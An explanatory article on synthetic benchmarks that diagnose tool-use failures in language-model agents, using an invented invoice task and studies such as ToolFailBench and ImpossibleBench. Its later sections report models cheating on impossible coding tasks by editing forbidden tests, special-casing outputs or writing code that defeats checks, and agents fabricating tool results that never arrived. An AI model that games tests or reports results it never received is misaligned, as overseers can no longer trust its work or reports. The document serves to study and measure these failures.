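# Failure modes that synthetic tool-use benchmarks can isolate in language-model agents

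## How a generated task can separate one failure from another

Synthetic tool-use benchmarks test language-model agents using tasks, tools and data that a computer program generates. A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. It becomes an agent when a second program lets it act, for example by looking up a record, running a calculation or writing a file, and then choose its next step based on the result. Agents fail in many ways that look alike from the outside, but researchers who write the task themselves can design it so that one kind of failure produces evidence that the others do not.

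An agent works in a loop. The model receives an instruction and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. It writes a tool call, a structured request to run one of those tools with given arguments. The harness, the program around the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model can read at that moment. The model then writes another call or gives its final answer. The harness ends the run when the model gives its final answer or reaches the limit on calls.

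A trace is the full record of a run. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a system for checking whether agents follow a procedure, stores each step's tool name, arguments, result and position in the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world after the run. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

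Most benchmarks reduce an agent's performance to a success rate. Roig (2025) points out in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* that a score of 75% does not show how the other quarter of the runs failed. To find out, Roig read 900 traces by hand, 30 for each of three models in each of ten scenarios. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) describe development teams that see a composite score move by a few points and cannot tell why. Teams need to know the reason because different failures need different repairs. A calculator helps an agent that adds badly but not one that stops too early. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (Anand, Wang and Du, 2026) starts from the objection that a single completion score does not distinguish between such failures.

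Longer tasks make failures harder to diagnose. If an agent handles each of twelve steps correctly 97% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes all twelve in about 69% of runs (0.97 to the twelfth power). An agent that never errs in the first eleven steps but fails the last one in three runs out of ten would have nearly the same success rate.

### Twelve invoices, five failed runs

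In an invented example task, an agent must report the total of twelve customers' unpaid invoices. One tool takes a customer's name and returns the amount that customer owes, and the harness allows 20 calls. The generating program has drawn these amounts, in dollars, for customers 1 to 12: 240, 310, 185, 420, 95, 270, 360, 150, 230, 405, 125 and 340. In a faultless run, the agent makes twelve calls and reports the correct total, $3,130.

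Suppose the agent stops after customer 9. The trace contains nine calls, and the answer is 2,260, the correct sum of the nine amounts. This failure is a skipped step, which means the agent never makes a required call or check, or makes it too late.

Another agent fetches all twelve amounts but answers 3,030, which is off by 100. This is an aggregation error, meaning a wrong count, total or comparison over several results. The term also covers totals that are wrong because items are missing, so the nine-customer run ends in an aggregation error too, though its arithmetic is correct and the missing calls caused the error.

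Guessing leaves a shorter trace. The agent fetches three bills, 240, 310 and 185, multiplies their sum by four and answers 2,940. This is a shortcut, a way of reaching an answer or a passing score without doing the work the task was meant to require. The guess is only 6% off. It would have passed if the generator had given every customer roughly the same bill and the grader had allowed a little tolerance.

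Working-memory loss is failure to use the current value of something the agent has already seen or computed, even when that value is still in its context. Here the agent makes all twelve calls, but when it adds the amounts owed, it uses customer 2's 310 instead of customer 7's 360 and answers 3,080. The wrong entry is visible if the agent writes out the sum, but if it writes only the total, the run looks the same as one in which it added the correct amounts and made an arithmetic error of 50.

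The remaining agent has everything it needs after the twelfth call but keeps calling tools. It fetches customers 1 to 8 again, reaches the limit of 20 calls and never answers. This is over-iteration, which means continuing to call tools when further calls are no longer worth making.

All five runs score zero, but the number of calls (three, nine, twelve or twenty) already distinguishes most of them. Researchers have long classified errors from traces in this way. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, brings together several catalogues of errors. One of them, ToolScan, has seven types of tool-use error, including too few calls and repeated calls. However, two of the invoice runs have the same twelve calls and a wrong total, so their calls don't distinguish them. A trace also records what the agent did, and the same action may have more than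 one cause. The agent that fetched eight customers again may have been unable to stop, or it may have lost the amounts and gone back for them.

### Changing the task to find the cause

To get at causes, the tester changes the task and runs it again. Four changes suit the invoice example. The tester can supply a second tool that adds whatever numbers the agent passes to it. The harness can restate, after each call, all the amounts found so far. The instruction can contain all twelve amounts, so that the task needs no tool. Or the harness can cut the limit to twelve calls and then ask for the answer. For an agent with exactly one of the five faults, the expected results are these:

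| Fault | A tool adds | Amounts restated | No tool needed | Limit of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after nine customers | fails | fails | passes | fails |
| Adds wrongly | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Guesses from three | fails | fails | passes | fails |
| Reuses an earlier amount | fails | passes | passes | fails |
| Calls on after the twelfth | fails | fails | passes | passes |

The adding tool corrects sums and also shows which numbers the agent used. The agent must pass all twelve numbers as arguments, so the trace now shows the 310 in customer 7's place, and we can see that the agent lost a value in a run that had looked like bad arithmetic. If an agent fails the version without tools, it cannot add twelve numbers, and better tool use would not help.

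Early stopping and guessing have identical rows, so none of the four changes separates them. Telling them apart requires the trace, which shows nine calls and an exact partial sum for early stopping, and three calls and an estimate for guessing.

Raising the call limit also helps separate the failures. If an agent allowed 40 calls answers 3,130 after call 24, it was checking its figures, and the old limit caused the failure. If it uses all 40, it has a stopping problem. A tester who sets the limit carelessly can produce either result by accident, which is presumably why Elkoussy and Perez tie it to difficulty. They allow 20 calls at the easiest of their five levels and 60 at the hardest, for procedures that need between 2 and 50. Counting calls per success is less informative because it detects waste only in runs that succeed. *TIDE-Bench* (2026) averages answer quality divided by the number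 of calls. If a right total counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, a right total earns 0.083 after twelve calls and 0.05 after twenty, but a wrong total earns zero after any number of calls.

Anand and colleagues tested how restating values affects an agent's performance. Each of their tasks has eight operations, and an operation succeeds only if the agent picks the option that matches a stored number. Every success changes one of the numbers. In one condition, the harness repeats all current numbers after each step. In the other, it shows them only at the start and then reports each change. Both conditions give the agent enough information to work out every number, so a gap in performance between them measures the difficulty of keeping track of the numbers.

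Before drawing conclusions about language models, they ran the tasks on short programs with known handicaps. One program keeps only two of the stored numbers in memory and guesses when it needs another. A second keeps all the numbers but examines only some of the options. Restating the numbers should improve the first program's results but not the second's. A test that cannot tell these two programs apart cannot diagnose failures in a less transparent agent. Almost all their evidence concerns such programs. The one small language model they ran at any scale completed none of its 256 tasks, so there was nothing to compare. The effect of changing a task is visible only if the agent passes some of the time and fails some of the time.

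They also document that changing one setting tends to change others, a problem that affects every row of the table above. When they made more operations wait for earlier ones, with the total still at eight, the number of valid orders fell from 40,320 to one, so the task became deeper and also left less choice of order. The invoice task has the same problem. Providing a tool for addition gives the agent one more tool to choose from and one more call to make. Restating the list of nine amounts takes up room in the context, and it may also remind the agent that three customers are missing. In that case, the restated list corrects a skipped step, but the tester concludes that it fixed a memory problem.

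### What the generator supplies

Testers generate the invoice task with a program instead of writing it by hand because they need hundreds of versions and because model outputs vary from run to run. The entries in the table therefore become rates over many trials. Procedural generation means producing many tasks from a program with adjustable settings, here the number of customers, the size of the bills, the number of irrelevant tools and the call limit. In *AgentLTL*, a template, a difficulty level and a seed (the number that fixes all the random draws) fully determine a task. The generator uses them to produce the instruction, the correct trace and the expected answer. Changing a setting while keeping the seed gives the same customers with the same bills under both conditions, so a lucky draw can't be mistaken for an effect of the setting.

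Because the program made the data, it also has every intermediate value. The correct running totals in the example begin 240, 550, 735, 1,155 and 1,250. If an agent reports 1,155 after the fourth customer and 1,260 after the fifth, it went wrong when adding 95, and a few lines of code can find the error. By contrast, a person had to read Roig's traces, which typically ran to tens of thousands of tokens each (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write).

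Fresh random names and numbers keep a model from relying on what it memorized in training. A model asked for a famous company's revenue may remember it and answer correctly without calling a tool, or trust an old figure over the one the tool returns. It can't do either with a company invented for the test. Roig's benchmark, KAMI, therefore draws new file names, text and database records for each trial. Elkoussy and Perez also give their tools labels such as "tool_a", so that the model can't infer the procedure from the names, and let the tools do the arithmetic. A generator can also make harder tasks once models have mastered the old ones. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) automatically generates an extension of *τ²-Bench*, which tests agents in customer-service conversations, and models that had nearly saturated the original scored lower on the extension.

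Distractors are tools or data that are available but not needed, such as a tool that returns invoices already paid. KAMI always loads 29 tools in five groups, and no task requires the groups for the web and the version-control program Git. One KAMI scenario has one relevant data file and three irrelevant ones. The most similar scenario has one file and no distractors, but it also requires two results instead of one, so a difference in score could come from the distractors, the number of results, or both.

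A control condition avoids this by using a version of the task that lacks only the difficulty under test. If the difficulty is the presence of irrelevant tools, the control keeps the same customers and question but removes those tools. Controls are also needed for behaviour that is right in some tasks and wrong in others. An agent that always calls a tool will look flawless on a test where every question needs one. Anthropic advises testing both where a behaviour should occur and where it should not, and *ToolFailBench* (2026) sets aside 250 of its 1,000 tasks as controls that need no tool.

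Some settings, such as the rate of random tool failures, are best left at zero until they are being studied. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) can make tool calls fail at random, and a failure rate of one in ten noticeably lowered performance at every difficulty level. If tools were unreliable in the invoice task, a second request for customer 4 might be a sensible retry, so the count of surplus calls would no longer measure over-iteration.

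### Earlier tests built this way

The approach predates language-model agents. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced twenty toy tasks, known as bAbI, each meant to check one skill, much as a software test checks one function. A simulated world of about four characters, six places and three objects generated short stories and their correct answers. In the counting task, Daniel picks up a football, drops it, then takes some milk and an apple, and the question is how many objects he is holding. The best system of the time averaged 93% over the twenty tasks but scored 85% on counting and 36% on finding a path between rooms, differences that the average alone would not show. The release also included a version with scrambled English words to test whether systems relied on outside knowledge. A system that had learned the task from the examples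 alone should score about as well on that version.

Later work applied the idea to long inputs and to tools. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) generated texts of adjustable length, with separate tasks for finding facts, following chains of variables and picking out the most frequent words. The seventeen models tested were almost perfect at finding one planted fact, but nearly all declined steeply on the full set of tasks as the input grew. The errors also differed in kind. When asked for the most common words in a list, one model returned "the", "an" and "a" without counting. *T-Eval* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) split tool use into planning, reasoning, choosing a tool, filling in arguments, formatting the request and reviewing the result. For several of these steps, it gave the model a correct partial solution and asked only for the next piece, so that an early mistake could not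 lower later scores. It also asked for the same content in two formats. The open model Qwen-72B scored 84.5 on filling in arguments in plain text but 66.1 in the strict data format JSON, so much of its trouble was with formatting.

### The cost of isolation

Each of these steps makes the task less like real work. An accounts department would get the total from its database with one query. Its difficulties would be disputed bills, two customers with the same name, or a payment that arrived that morning, and the generator has removed all of them. T-Eval's correct partial solutions prevent early errors from spreading, which is one of the main ways agents fail in real runs. Albayaydh and colleagues repeatedly found in the studies they surveyed that competence at the parts of a task did not ensure success at the whole.

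Weston and colleagues called their synthetic tasks "not a substitute for real data". Hsieh and colleagues could not check their word-counting and variable-tracking tasks against realistic ones, because they lacked realistic tasks that were easy to grade. Chen and colleagues did compare their component tests with a test that judged whole responses. The results broadly agreed, except that the small model Qwen-7B beat GPT-3.5 in 52% of the whole-response comparisons but scored 59.5 on the component tests, against GPT-3.5's 84.0. Chen and colleagues took this as evidence that whole-response judging is inaccurate, but it could equally mean that the component tests leave out something that matters.

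Weston and colleagues argued for using toy tasks all the same. A system that passes may be far from generally competent, but one that fails will probably also fail at real tasks that need the same reasoning. This argument is persuasive for a task like adding up twelve invoices, because plenty of office work requires that skill. It is weaker when the artificial setting itself might cause the failure, for example through a tool called "tool_a" or a call limit that no employer would impose. The tester then needs one more control, with ordinary tool names and a generous call limit, before blaming the agent.

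## Answering without the tool, or against what it returned

The simplest tool-use task needs one call. An agent can still fail it by answering without the call, or by making the call and then reporting something else. A correct answer can hide either failure if the model remembers the fact from training. Testers can rule out memory by asking about invented companies. Alternatively, they can ask about something the model probably remembers and have the tool return a different value, so that the answer shows whether the model followed its memory or the tool.

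LangChain's *Benchmarking Agent Tool Use* (2023), a post by a company that makes software for building agents, includes an early example. In its Multiverse Math task, arithmetic tools such as addition and multiplication return altered results. In LangChain's documentation, *Multiverse Math*, 2 + 5 gives 8.2 and 2 × 4 gives 8.8. LangChain tells the model that it is in an alternate mathematical universe and must not rely on its own knowledge of arithmetic. Asked to divide 131,778 by 2, GPT-4 called the division tool, received 32,944.5 and answered 65,589. LangChain called this a memorized answer, but the true quotient is 65,889, so the answer matched neither the tool's result nor ordinary arithmetic. GPT-4 also seemed to do worse than the older GPT-3.5, perhaps because its habits from training were stronger. But with only 20 test questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 11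 points, so the ranking is weak evidence of a real difference.

### Traps and controls

Harsh Soni of the University of California, Berkeley, used the same idea on a larger scale in *ToolFailBench*, published in July 2026. Its tasks cover finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, with 150 traps, 50 controls and nine tools in each field. In a trap, a mock tool returns a value that Soni fixed in advance and that contradicts what the model probably remembers. In Soni's illustration, a stock-price tool returns $247.83 when the training data suggests about $180. If the model answers $180, it did not use the tool's value, but Soni does not take this as proof that it remembered the price, since the model might have made the number up.

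The controls are common-knowledge questions with the same nine tools attached. In finance, for example, they are about concepts and mechanisms, which the model should explain without calling a tool.

Each run has two steps. In the first, the model reads the question and decides whether to call a tool. If it writes a valid call, it receives the mock result. In the second, the harness disables the tools and the model writes its answer. The trace therefore records separately whether the model made the call and what it did with the result.

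A run on a trap is correct if the model calls the expected tool and reports the returned value. It counts as a skipped tool if the model makes no valid call, and as an ignored result if the model calls the tool but still answers $180. It counts as fabricated output if the answer contains structured details that the tool never returned, such as an invented filing date. On a control, any tool call counts as unnecessary, even if the answer is good, and a direct answer is marked right or wrong.

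Three raters label each run. One is a short program that checks the trace for an executed call and the answer for the returned value. The other two are language models, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-4.7, which read the trace and apply written definitions of the labels. The final label is the majority's, or the program's if all three disagree, as they did in 1.5% of cases. Soni added the model judges because the program marks correct answers as failures when they express the value in different words. The two models outvoted the program in 8.4% of cases.

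### Skipped tools and ignored results

Grok-4.3 did best of the 19 models, using tools cleanly on 86.33% of the traps. The next two scored 84.11% and 82.68%, and Soni treats the three as a leading group because their margins of error overlap. Results for six of the models, in percent, were:

| Model | Clean use | Skipped tool | Ignored result | Fabricated output | Needless call on controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
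| Grok-4.3 | 86.33 | 11.80 | 1.74 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.28 | 15.64 | 4.41 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.00 | 18.57 | 2.02 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.28 | 28.53 | 5.11 | 1.08 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.58 | 24.23 | 11.17 | 2.02 | 77.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.32 | 20.64 | 30.43 | 1.61 | 98.39 |

Every model except Llama-3.1-8B skipped the tool more often than it ignored the result, usually by a wide margin. When Grok-4.3 did not skip the tool, it used the result cleanly about 98% of the time. So most of these models report a surprising value once they have it, and their larger problem is skipping the call. They may skip it because they remember an answer, but the design can't establish this. That would take a further control that asks the same questions about invented companies, to see whether models skip less when they have nothing to remember.

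Llama-3.1-8B called a tool on 98.39% of the questions that needed none, but was labeled as skipping the tool on 20.64% of the questions that needed one. A model that calls tools so often is unlikely to hold back only when they are necessary, so some of these skips are probably wrong choices among the nine available tools. The program accepts any executed call, but the model judges check for the expected tool and also count a refusal to answer as a skip. The other models' skips may also include wrong choices of tool.

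On the controls, 17 models made needless calls at most 1.61% of the time, and only the two Llama-3.1 models exceeded that. Llama-3.1-70B answered 8.91% of the controls correctly and Qwen2.5-72B 98.00%. Most of this 89-point gap reflects needless calls, because a run with a call can't count as correct. Soni concludes from the pair that size alone does not explain restraint, which seems right. Soni's attribution of the difference to model family and training is plausible, but two models from different companies differ in too many ways for one comparison to settle it.

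Scores also depend on the labelling method. Average clean use is 75.02% by majority vote and 71.05% by the program alone. The difference is 7.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, which beats the small Qwen3.5-9B by more than six points under the vote but loses to it under the program. Soni argues that the vote leaves the main findings unchanged, and the contrast between Llama and Qwen is too large for the choice of rater to matter. That choice can matter when two models are only a few points apart.

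The comparison between fields is less reliable. By the program's labels, the median rate of ignored results, excluding the Llama models, was 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that remembered share prices and market values compete with the returned ones. However, the three raters agreed least on finance, and the program is the rater that mistakes rephrased values for ignored ones. Some of the difference may therefore come from how the models worded their answers.

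### Reasons to distrust a tool

A person who looked up a familiar company and found an absurd share price would suspect the website. In a trap, the model has the same reason to doubt the tool's result, but raters mark it down for acting on that doubt. This is a serious objection to counting every ignored result as a failure.

Soni comes closest to addressing this in the instructions to the model. The finance version states that "the tool return is ground truth" and that the model's training data is months or years old. If a value looks odd, the model may remark on it, but only after reporting it. A model that withholds the value therefore disobeys a clear instruction, whatever its reasons. But a good score then shows only that a model accepts a tool's output when told to, which may not predict what it does without that instruction.

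The results by field are some evidence against distrust as the cause. Share prices change every day, so an unfamiliar price is easy to accept. If models ignored results because they had good reason to doubt them, finance should have had fewer ignored results than the other fields, but by the program's labels it had the most.

Soni acknowledges that the single-turn format is another limit. A deployed agent could check a doubtful figure by calling a second tool or retrying the first. Here the harness has already disabled the tools, so the model must either report the value or reject it. The tasks also do not test chains of calls or recovery from earlier mistakes.

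Other experiments show that unconditional trust in tools can cause errors. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports on models that solve 85.2% to 93.6% of problems without help. When a tool returned a corrupted result, these models adopted it on 49.1% to 60.2% of the items they could answer correctly alone. One corrupted search result gave "11" as the name of the German chancellor. Under ToolFailBench's labels, repeating that answer would count as clean tool use.

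Models also commonly make the opposite error of ignoring a correct tool result. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) tested four models with tools on four mathematics datasets. In every combination of model and dataset, this error occurred in at least 15% of failures.

Whether memory or tools give more reliable answers varies by model. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, had models answer the same questions once from memory and once with tools. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted on 14.1% of questions. Only the tool-based answer was right on 7.2%, and only the remembered answer was right on 2.7%. Qwen2.5-72B did better from memory, with only the remembered answer right on 11.6% and only the tool-based answer right on 8.3%. These figures include cases where the model misused a working tool, so they measure the reliability of the model and its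 tools together.

Agents need to tell good tool results from bad ones. *Tools Fail* (2024) drew early attention to "silent" errors, wrong outputs that come without an error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) later compared silent and reported errors over 1,920 trials with six models. Agents treated a failure as a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool reported an error and 58.8% of the time when it returned a well-formed wrong value. They also reported nonexistent problems at a rate of 26.8%, so part of the 58.8% is probably indiscriminate suspicion. A trap design could test whether a model can tell the difference by mixing surprising but true values with false ones and giving the model a way to check them. A model that always trusted the tool, or always doubted it, would then not score well.

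### Needless calls on easy questions

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found needless tool calls in Qwen models as well as Llama, whereas ToolFailBench's controls suggest that they are peculiar to Llama. Most tasks in their benchmark, When2Tool, need at most one kind of tool and come in easy, medium and hard versions. The calculator questions range from 20 + 20 to arithmetic in the trillions, and the lookup questions from the capital of France to facts about invented entities. Without any instruction on when to use tools, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B made 864.

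The two benchmarks probably give different results because their easy questions differ. Soni's controls are requests for explanations, which the model is instructed to answer directly. When2Tool's easy questions are ones the tool is meant for, and a model with a calculator has some reason to use it for a sum. Some of the calls on easy tasks were also needed, since accuracy on those tasks fell by an average of 18.1 points when Sun and colleagues told the models not to use tools.

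Milder instructions did not work well. Asking models to use tools "only if necessary" hardly changed the number of calls. Describing tools as expensive reduced calls, but it did so even on hard tasks, where the models needed them. For each reduction of one call per task, Qwen3-4B lost 17.3 points of accuracy on easy tasks and 42.4 on hard ones. Asking models to reason first about whether they needed a tool helped some of them on easy tasks. However, Llama-3.1-8B said it would call tools but did not write valid calls, and its accuracy dropped from 79.5% to 31.2%.

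Sun and colleagues then examined the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes while reading a prompt and uses to generate its reply. They recorded which tasks each model failed without tools, then trained a probe, a linear classifier, to predict those failures from the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model began its reply. On new tasks, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random task that needs the tool above a random task that does not, so guessing gives 0.5.

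They then used the probe to select the opening sentence of the model's reply, for example "I can solve this directly without using a tool." The model continued from that sentence but could still go against it. Tool calls fell by 38% and average accuracy fell by 1.7 points. The change in accuracy varied widely across models, with Llama-3.1-8B losing almost ten points and Llama-3.3-70B gaining about five.

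Sun and colleagues infer that models already know when they need a tool but fail to act on it. "Know" may be too strong, because the probe could be picking up signs that a question is hard, such as very large numbers or unfamiliar names, which the model may never connect with its own chance of success. To check this, they trained a second probe on Qwen3-4B only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At a similar number of calls, it led to 82.2% accuracy, against 84.8% for the original. Difficulty therefore seems to account for a good part of the signal but not all of it, though some of the gap may arise because the second probe had fewer training examples. When they applied the original probe to six sets of real search questions without retraining it, its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.80, which is well above chance but much lower than on the synthetic tasks.

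### Reporting results that no tool returned

Soni ran 22 models and left three out of the ranking. One had produced garbled text because of a formatting fault. The other two, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, never executed a clean call on any trap, yet several of their answers gave a plausible value and cited a tool as its source. For mistral-7b, the software that parses the model's calls may be partly to blame. Soni considers glm-4-9b the clearer case, so the ranking omits one of the plainest examples of the failure it measures. The label for these runs, "skipped tool", also understates the failure, since the model claimed to have used a tool that never ran.

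Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured the share of runs in which each of 13 agents fabricated a tool's result, reporting one it had not received. The share ranged from zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. The true rates are probably higher, because Gurram's detection rule misses about a third of the cases that a model judge flags.

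Much of this came from the harness, which has the model write its tool call and final answer as plain text and does not interrupt it after the call. In 462 of the 469 proprietary-model runs in which no tool call was executed, the model had written both at once, and the harness accepted the answer and ended the run. Qwen2.5-14B issued calls in 61% of runs under this harness and in 93.5% when it could use its built-in format for tool calls. But GPT-4o called a tool in all 50 of its runs under the same harness, so the failures also depend partly on the model. ToolFailBench's two-step protocol guards against the harness problem by running the call before asking for the final answer.

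An agent that makes no calls can also look robust. Gurram replaced one argument in each agent's first call with a wrong one, such as Manchester for London, to see whether the agent would notice. Gemini-2.0-Flash executed almost no calls, so there was rarely an argument to replace, and in an earlier analysis it appeared to reject 95% of these errors. Agents that did make calls seldom recovered. Of the 516 runs that ended correctly with the original call, 286 ended wrongly with the altered one.

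Models also invent results after a proper call. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced the model to call a tool that always returned something unusable, such as a corrupted account balance. Their main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, replied dishonestly in 14.10% of runs, almost always by asserting a value. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error and 45.3% when it reported success but returned a redacted value. The 45.3% may overstate the deception, because repeating the unusable text counts as fabrication, even though few users would mistake a balance of "[REDACTED]" for a number.

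The experiments by Sethi and colleagues also bear on Soni's instruction to treat the tool as ground truth. Telling the model to base its answer on the returned value raised fabrication from 8.43% to 13.95%, and also raised it in three other models, although a stricter wording gave a slightly lower rate of 12.06%. Requiring the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed helped most, reducing dishonest replies to 0.87%. Soni's instructions provide for reporting failure when a tool returns an error or nothing, but a model that receives a well-formed but doubtful number must still report that number first.

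## Passing the check without doing the task

An agent can avoid a task by answering from memory without using its tools. It can also use its tools well but aim only to pass the check that scores it. In programming, that check is usually a set of unit tests, which run the agent's program on fixed inputs and compare the results with expected values. An agent that writes a program that just returns those values will pass without solving the problem, and someone has to read the code to find out. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests of existing coding tasks so that an honest solution must fail, which means that any pass comes from a shortcut.

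### How the tasks become impossible

Zhong and colleagues built their benchmark from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained algorithm problems, and SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks in real Python projects with many files. They had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests in two ways. A one-off change replaces one expected value with a wrong one. A conflicting change copies an existing check and gives the copy a different expected value, so the same input has to produce two different results. The finished benchmark has 103 LiveCodeBench tasks and 349 SWE-bench tasks, each in both versions.

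A language model can make such an edit incorrectly, so for SWE-bench they ran every altered test on both the project's accepted repair and the unrepaired code, and kept the task only if both failed. If the accepted repair passed, an agent could still succeed honestly, and if the unrepaired code passed, it could succeed by doing nothing. This check removed 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions, so they could not check its altered tests this way, and an agent may be able to pass a few of them without cheating.

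On SWE-bench, the agent can run shell commands and Python, edit files and write down its reasoning, for up to 50 turns. It can open and change the test files, though its instructions forbid changing them. The main LiveCodeBench results come from a simpler setup without tools, where the model reads the tests in its prompt and submits code. In both, the agent may submit up to ten times, and the harness reports the failed tests after each attempt. The cheating rate is the share of impossible tasks that the agent passes, so the ideal score is zero.

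### A sum that is off by one

Suppose an agent must write a function that returns the sum of a list of bills. Two tests correctly require a result of 550 for bills of 240 and 310, and 185 for a single bill of 185. A third test has been altered to require 366 for bills of 95 and 270, when the correct sum is 365. The agent is told to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong.

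| Response | Passes? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Adds correctly and reports the faulty test | No | The agent noticed the conflict and followed instructions |
| Adds correctly and says nothing | No | The agent followed the specification, perhaps without noticing the conflict |
| Adds wrongly because of a bug | No | The agent cannot write the function |
| Returns 366 for this one list | Yes | The agent put the test above the specification |
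| Changes 366 to 365 in the test file | Yes | The function is right, but the agent broke the ban on editing tests |
| Adds 1 to every total from 200 to 500 | Yes | The agent bent the function to fit, or misjudged what the user wanted |

An agent that cannot program looks honest on this test, so the cheating rate means little without the model's score on the unaltered tasks, which Zhong and colleagues also report. Researchers disagree about the last row. Zhong and colleagues count any pass as cheating, but *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reused their tasks and treated a general formula that happens to fit the tests as honest.

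In the conflicting version, one test passes only if the function returns 365 for the list, and another only if it returns 366. An ordinary function returns the same sum each time, so neither the special case nor the bent rule can pass both. To pass, the agent has to edit the tests or write code that behaves abnormally, for example by changing its answer between identical calls or returning an object that counts as equal to anything, and either is hard to do by mistake.

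### Rates for the 2025 models

On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated on 76%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 on 48% and o3 on 39%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated on 54%, Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%. Rates were much lower on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 cheated on 3 of the 103 one-off tasks (2.9%). But the two benchmarks also differ in their prompts and tools, and most models cheated more when Zhong and colleagues gave them tools on LiveCodeBench.

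Models also cheated in different ways. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, editing the tests accounted for over 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 spread their cheating across four methods, including writing special cases and the two kinds of abnormal code described above.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally cheat more, although Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Weaker models may cheat less partly because they lack the skill to do it. Models cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easier, perhaps because a model has to find its way around the project's code even to take a shortcut.

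### Instructions, access and a way out

The wording of the instructions had the largest effect. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. The loosest asked the model to follow the specification and pass all tests, while the strictest told it to stop and explain any flawed test rather than write code just to pass it. Under stricter prompts, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1%, and o3's from over 85% to 33%. Performance on the unaltered tasks did not change significantly. Wording mattered less on SWE-bench. The rates given above come from a strict prompt, and a looser one raised GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks from 54% to 66% and Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

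Hiding the tests cut cheating on SWE-bench to nearly zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks. Letting agents read the tests without changing them restored those scores. Read-only access worked well against Opus 4.1, which relied on editing the tests, but did not prevent other shortcuts. A few agents passed even with hidden tests, mostly because their code was general enough to handle unexpected tests, so a pass is strong but not conclusive evidence of a shortcut.

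Another change let agents that found an error in the task submit a fixed phrase asking for human intervention, which ended the run. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it did much less for Opus 4.1. Without the phrase, an agent that obeys the instruction to stop gets its submission back as a failure and has to continue. A revised version of *ImpossibleBench* describes a run in which GPT-5 wrote a correct solution, identified the contradictory test and declined to change it, but wrote code to defeat the test after five failed attempts. For the OpenAI models, much of the headline rate seems to measure whether they continue to avoid cheating after repeated rejection, rather than whether they cheat at the first opportunity.

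### When the test looks like the real instruction

In ordinary software work, tests often specify a requirement more precisely than the written description does. If the two conflict, a programmer might reasonably decide that the description is out of date. A model that makes the same decision has misjudged what the user wants, and it would be wrong to call this cheating.

Zhong and colleagues answer that their instructions put the specification first. This answer holds for the strict prompts. The loosest prompt also requires all tests to pass, so the model must break one instruction or the other, and a high pass rate under that prompt is weak evidence about honesty. The conflicting tasks also support their answer, since no coherent specification could require both results.

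In some runs, models also recognized the flaw before going around it. In the revised *ImpossibleBench*, Sonnet 3.7 remarked that a test made no sense, reversed it despite the ban, and said so in its summary. The model o3 noticed that a test contradicted itself and recalled the instruction to stop, but reasoned that its job was to fix the issue and "I can't just stop." These selected examples do not show how common such reasoning is. In another run, Opus 4.1 changed correct code to match a faulty test and justified the change as compatibility with older versions. Zhong and colleagues leave open whether it was making an excuse or had misunderstood the task.

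A direct way to check whether agents cheat because they trust the test is to tell them the test is wrong. Vaid did this in a setting that strongly encouraged cheating, where each agent could see a teammate's special-cased code marked as accepted. With an added note that the test was known to be faulty, cheating fell from 86% to 44% of runs for GPT-4.1, from 61% to 32% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Trust in the test may explain about half of the cheating in the first two models and at most a small part in Luna. These shares could be too high, because the note may also have reminded agents of the rule.

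### Newer models on impossible tasks

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on the LiveCodeBench tasks with tools. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90 one-off tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 90 and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 60. None passed a conflicting task. Haiku is the smallest of the three and Opus the largest, so cheating did not simply rise with capability.

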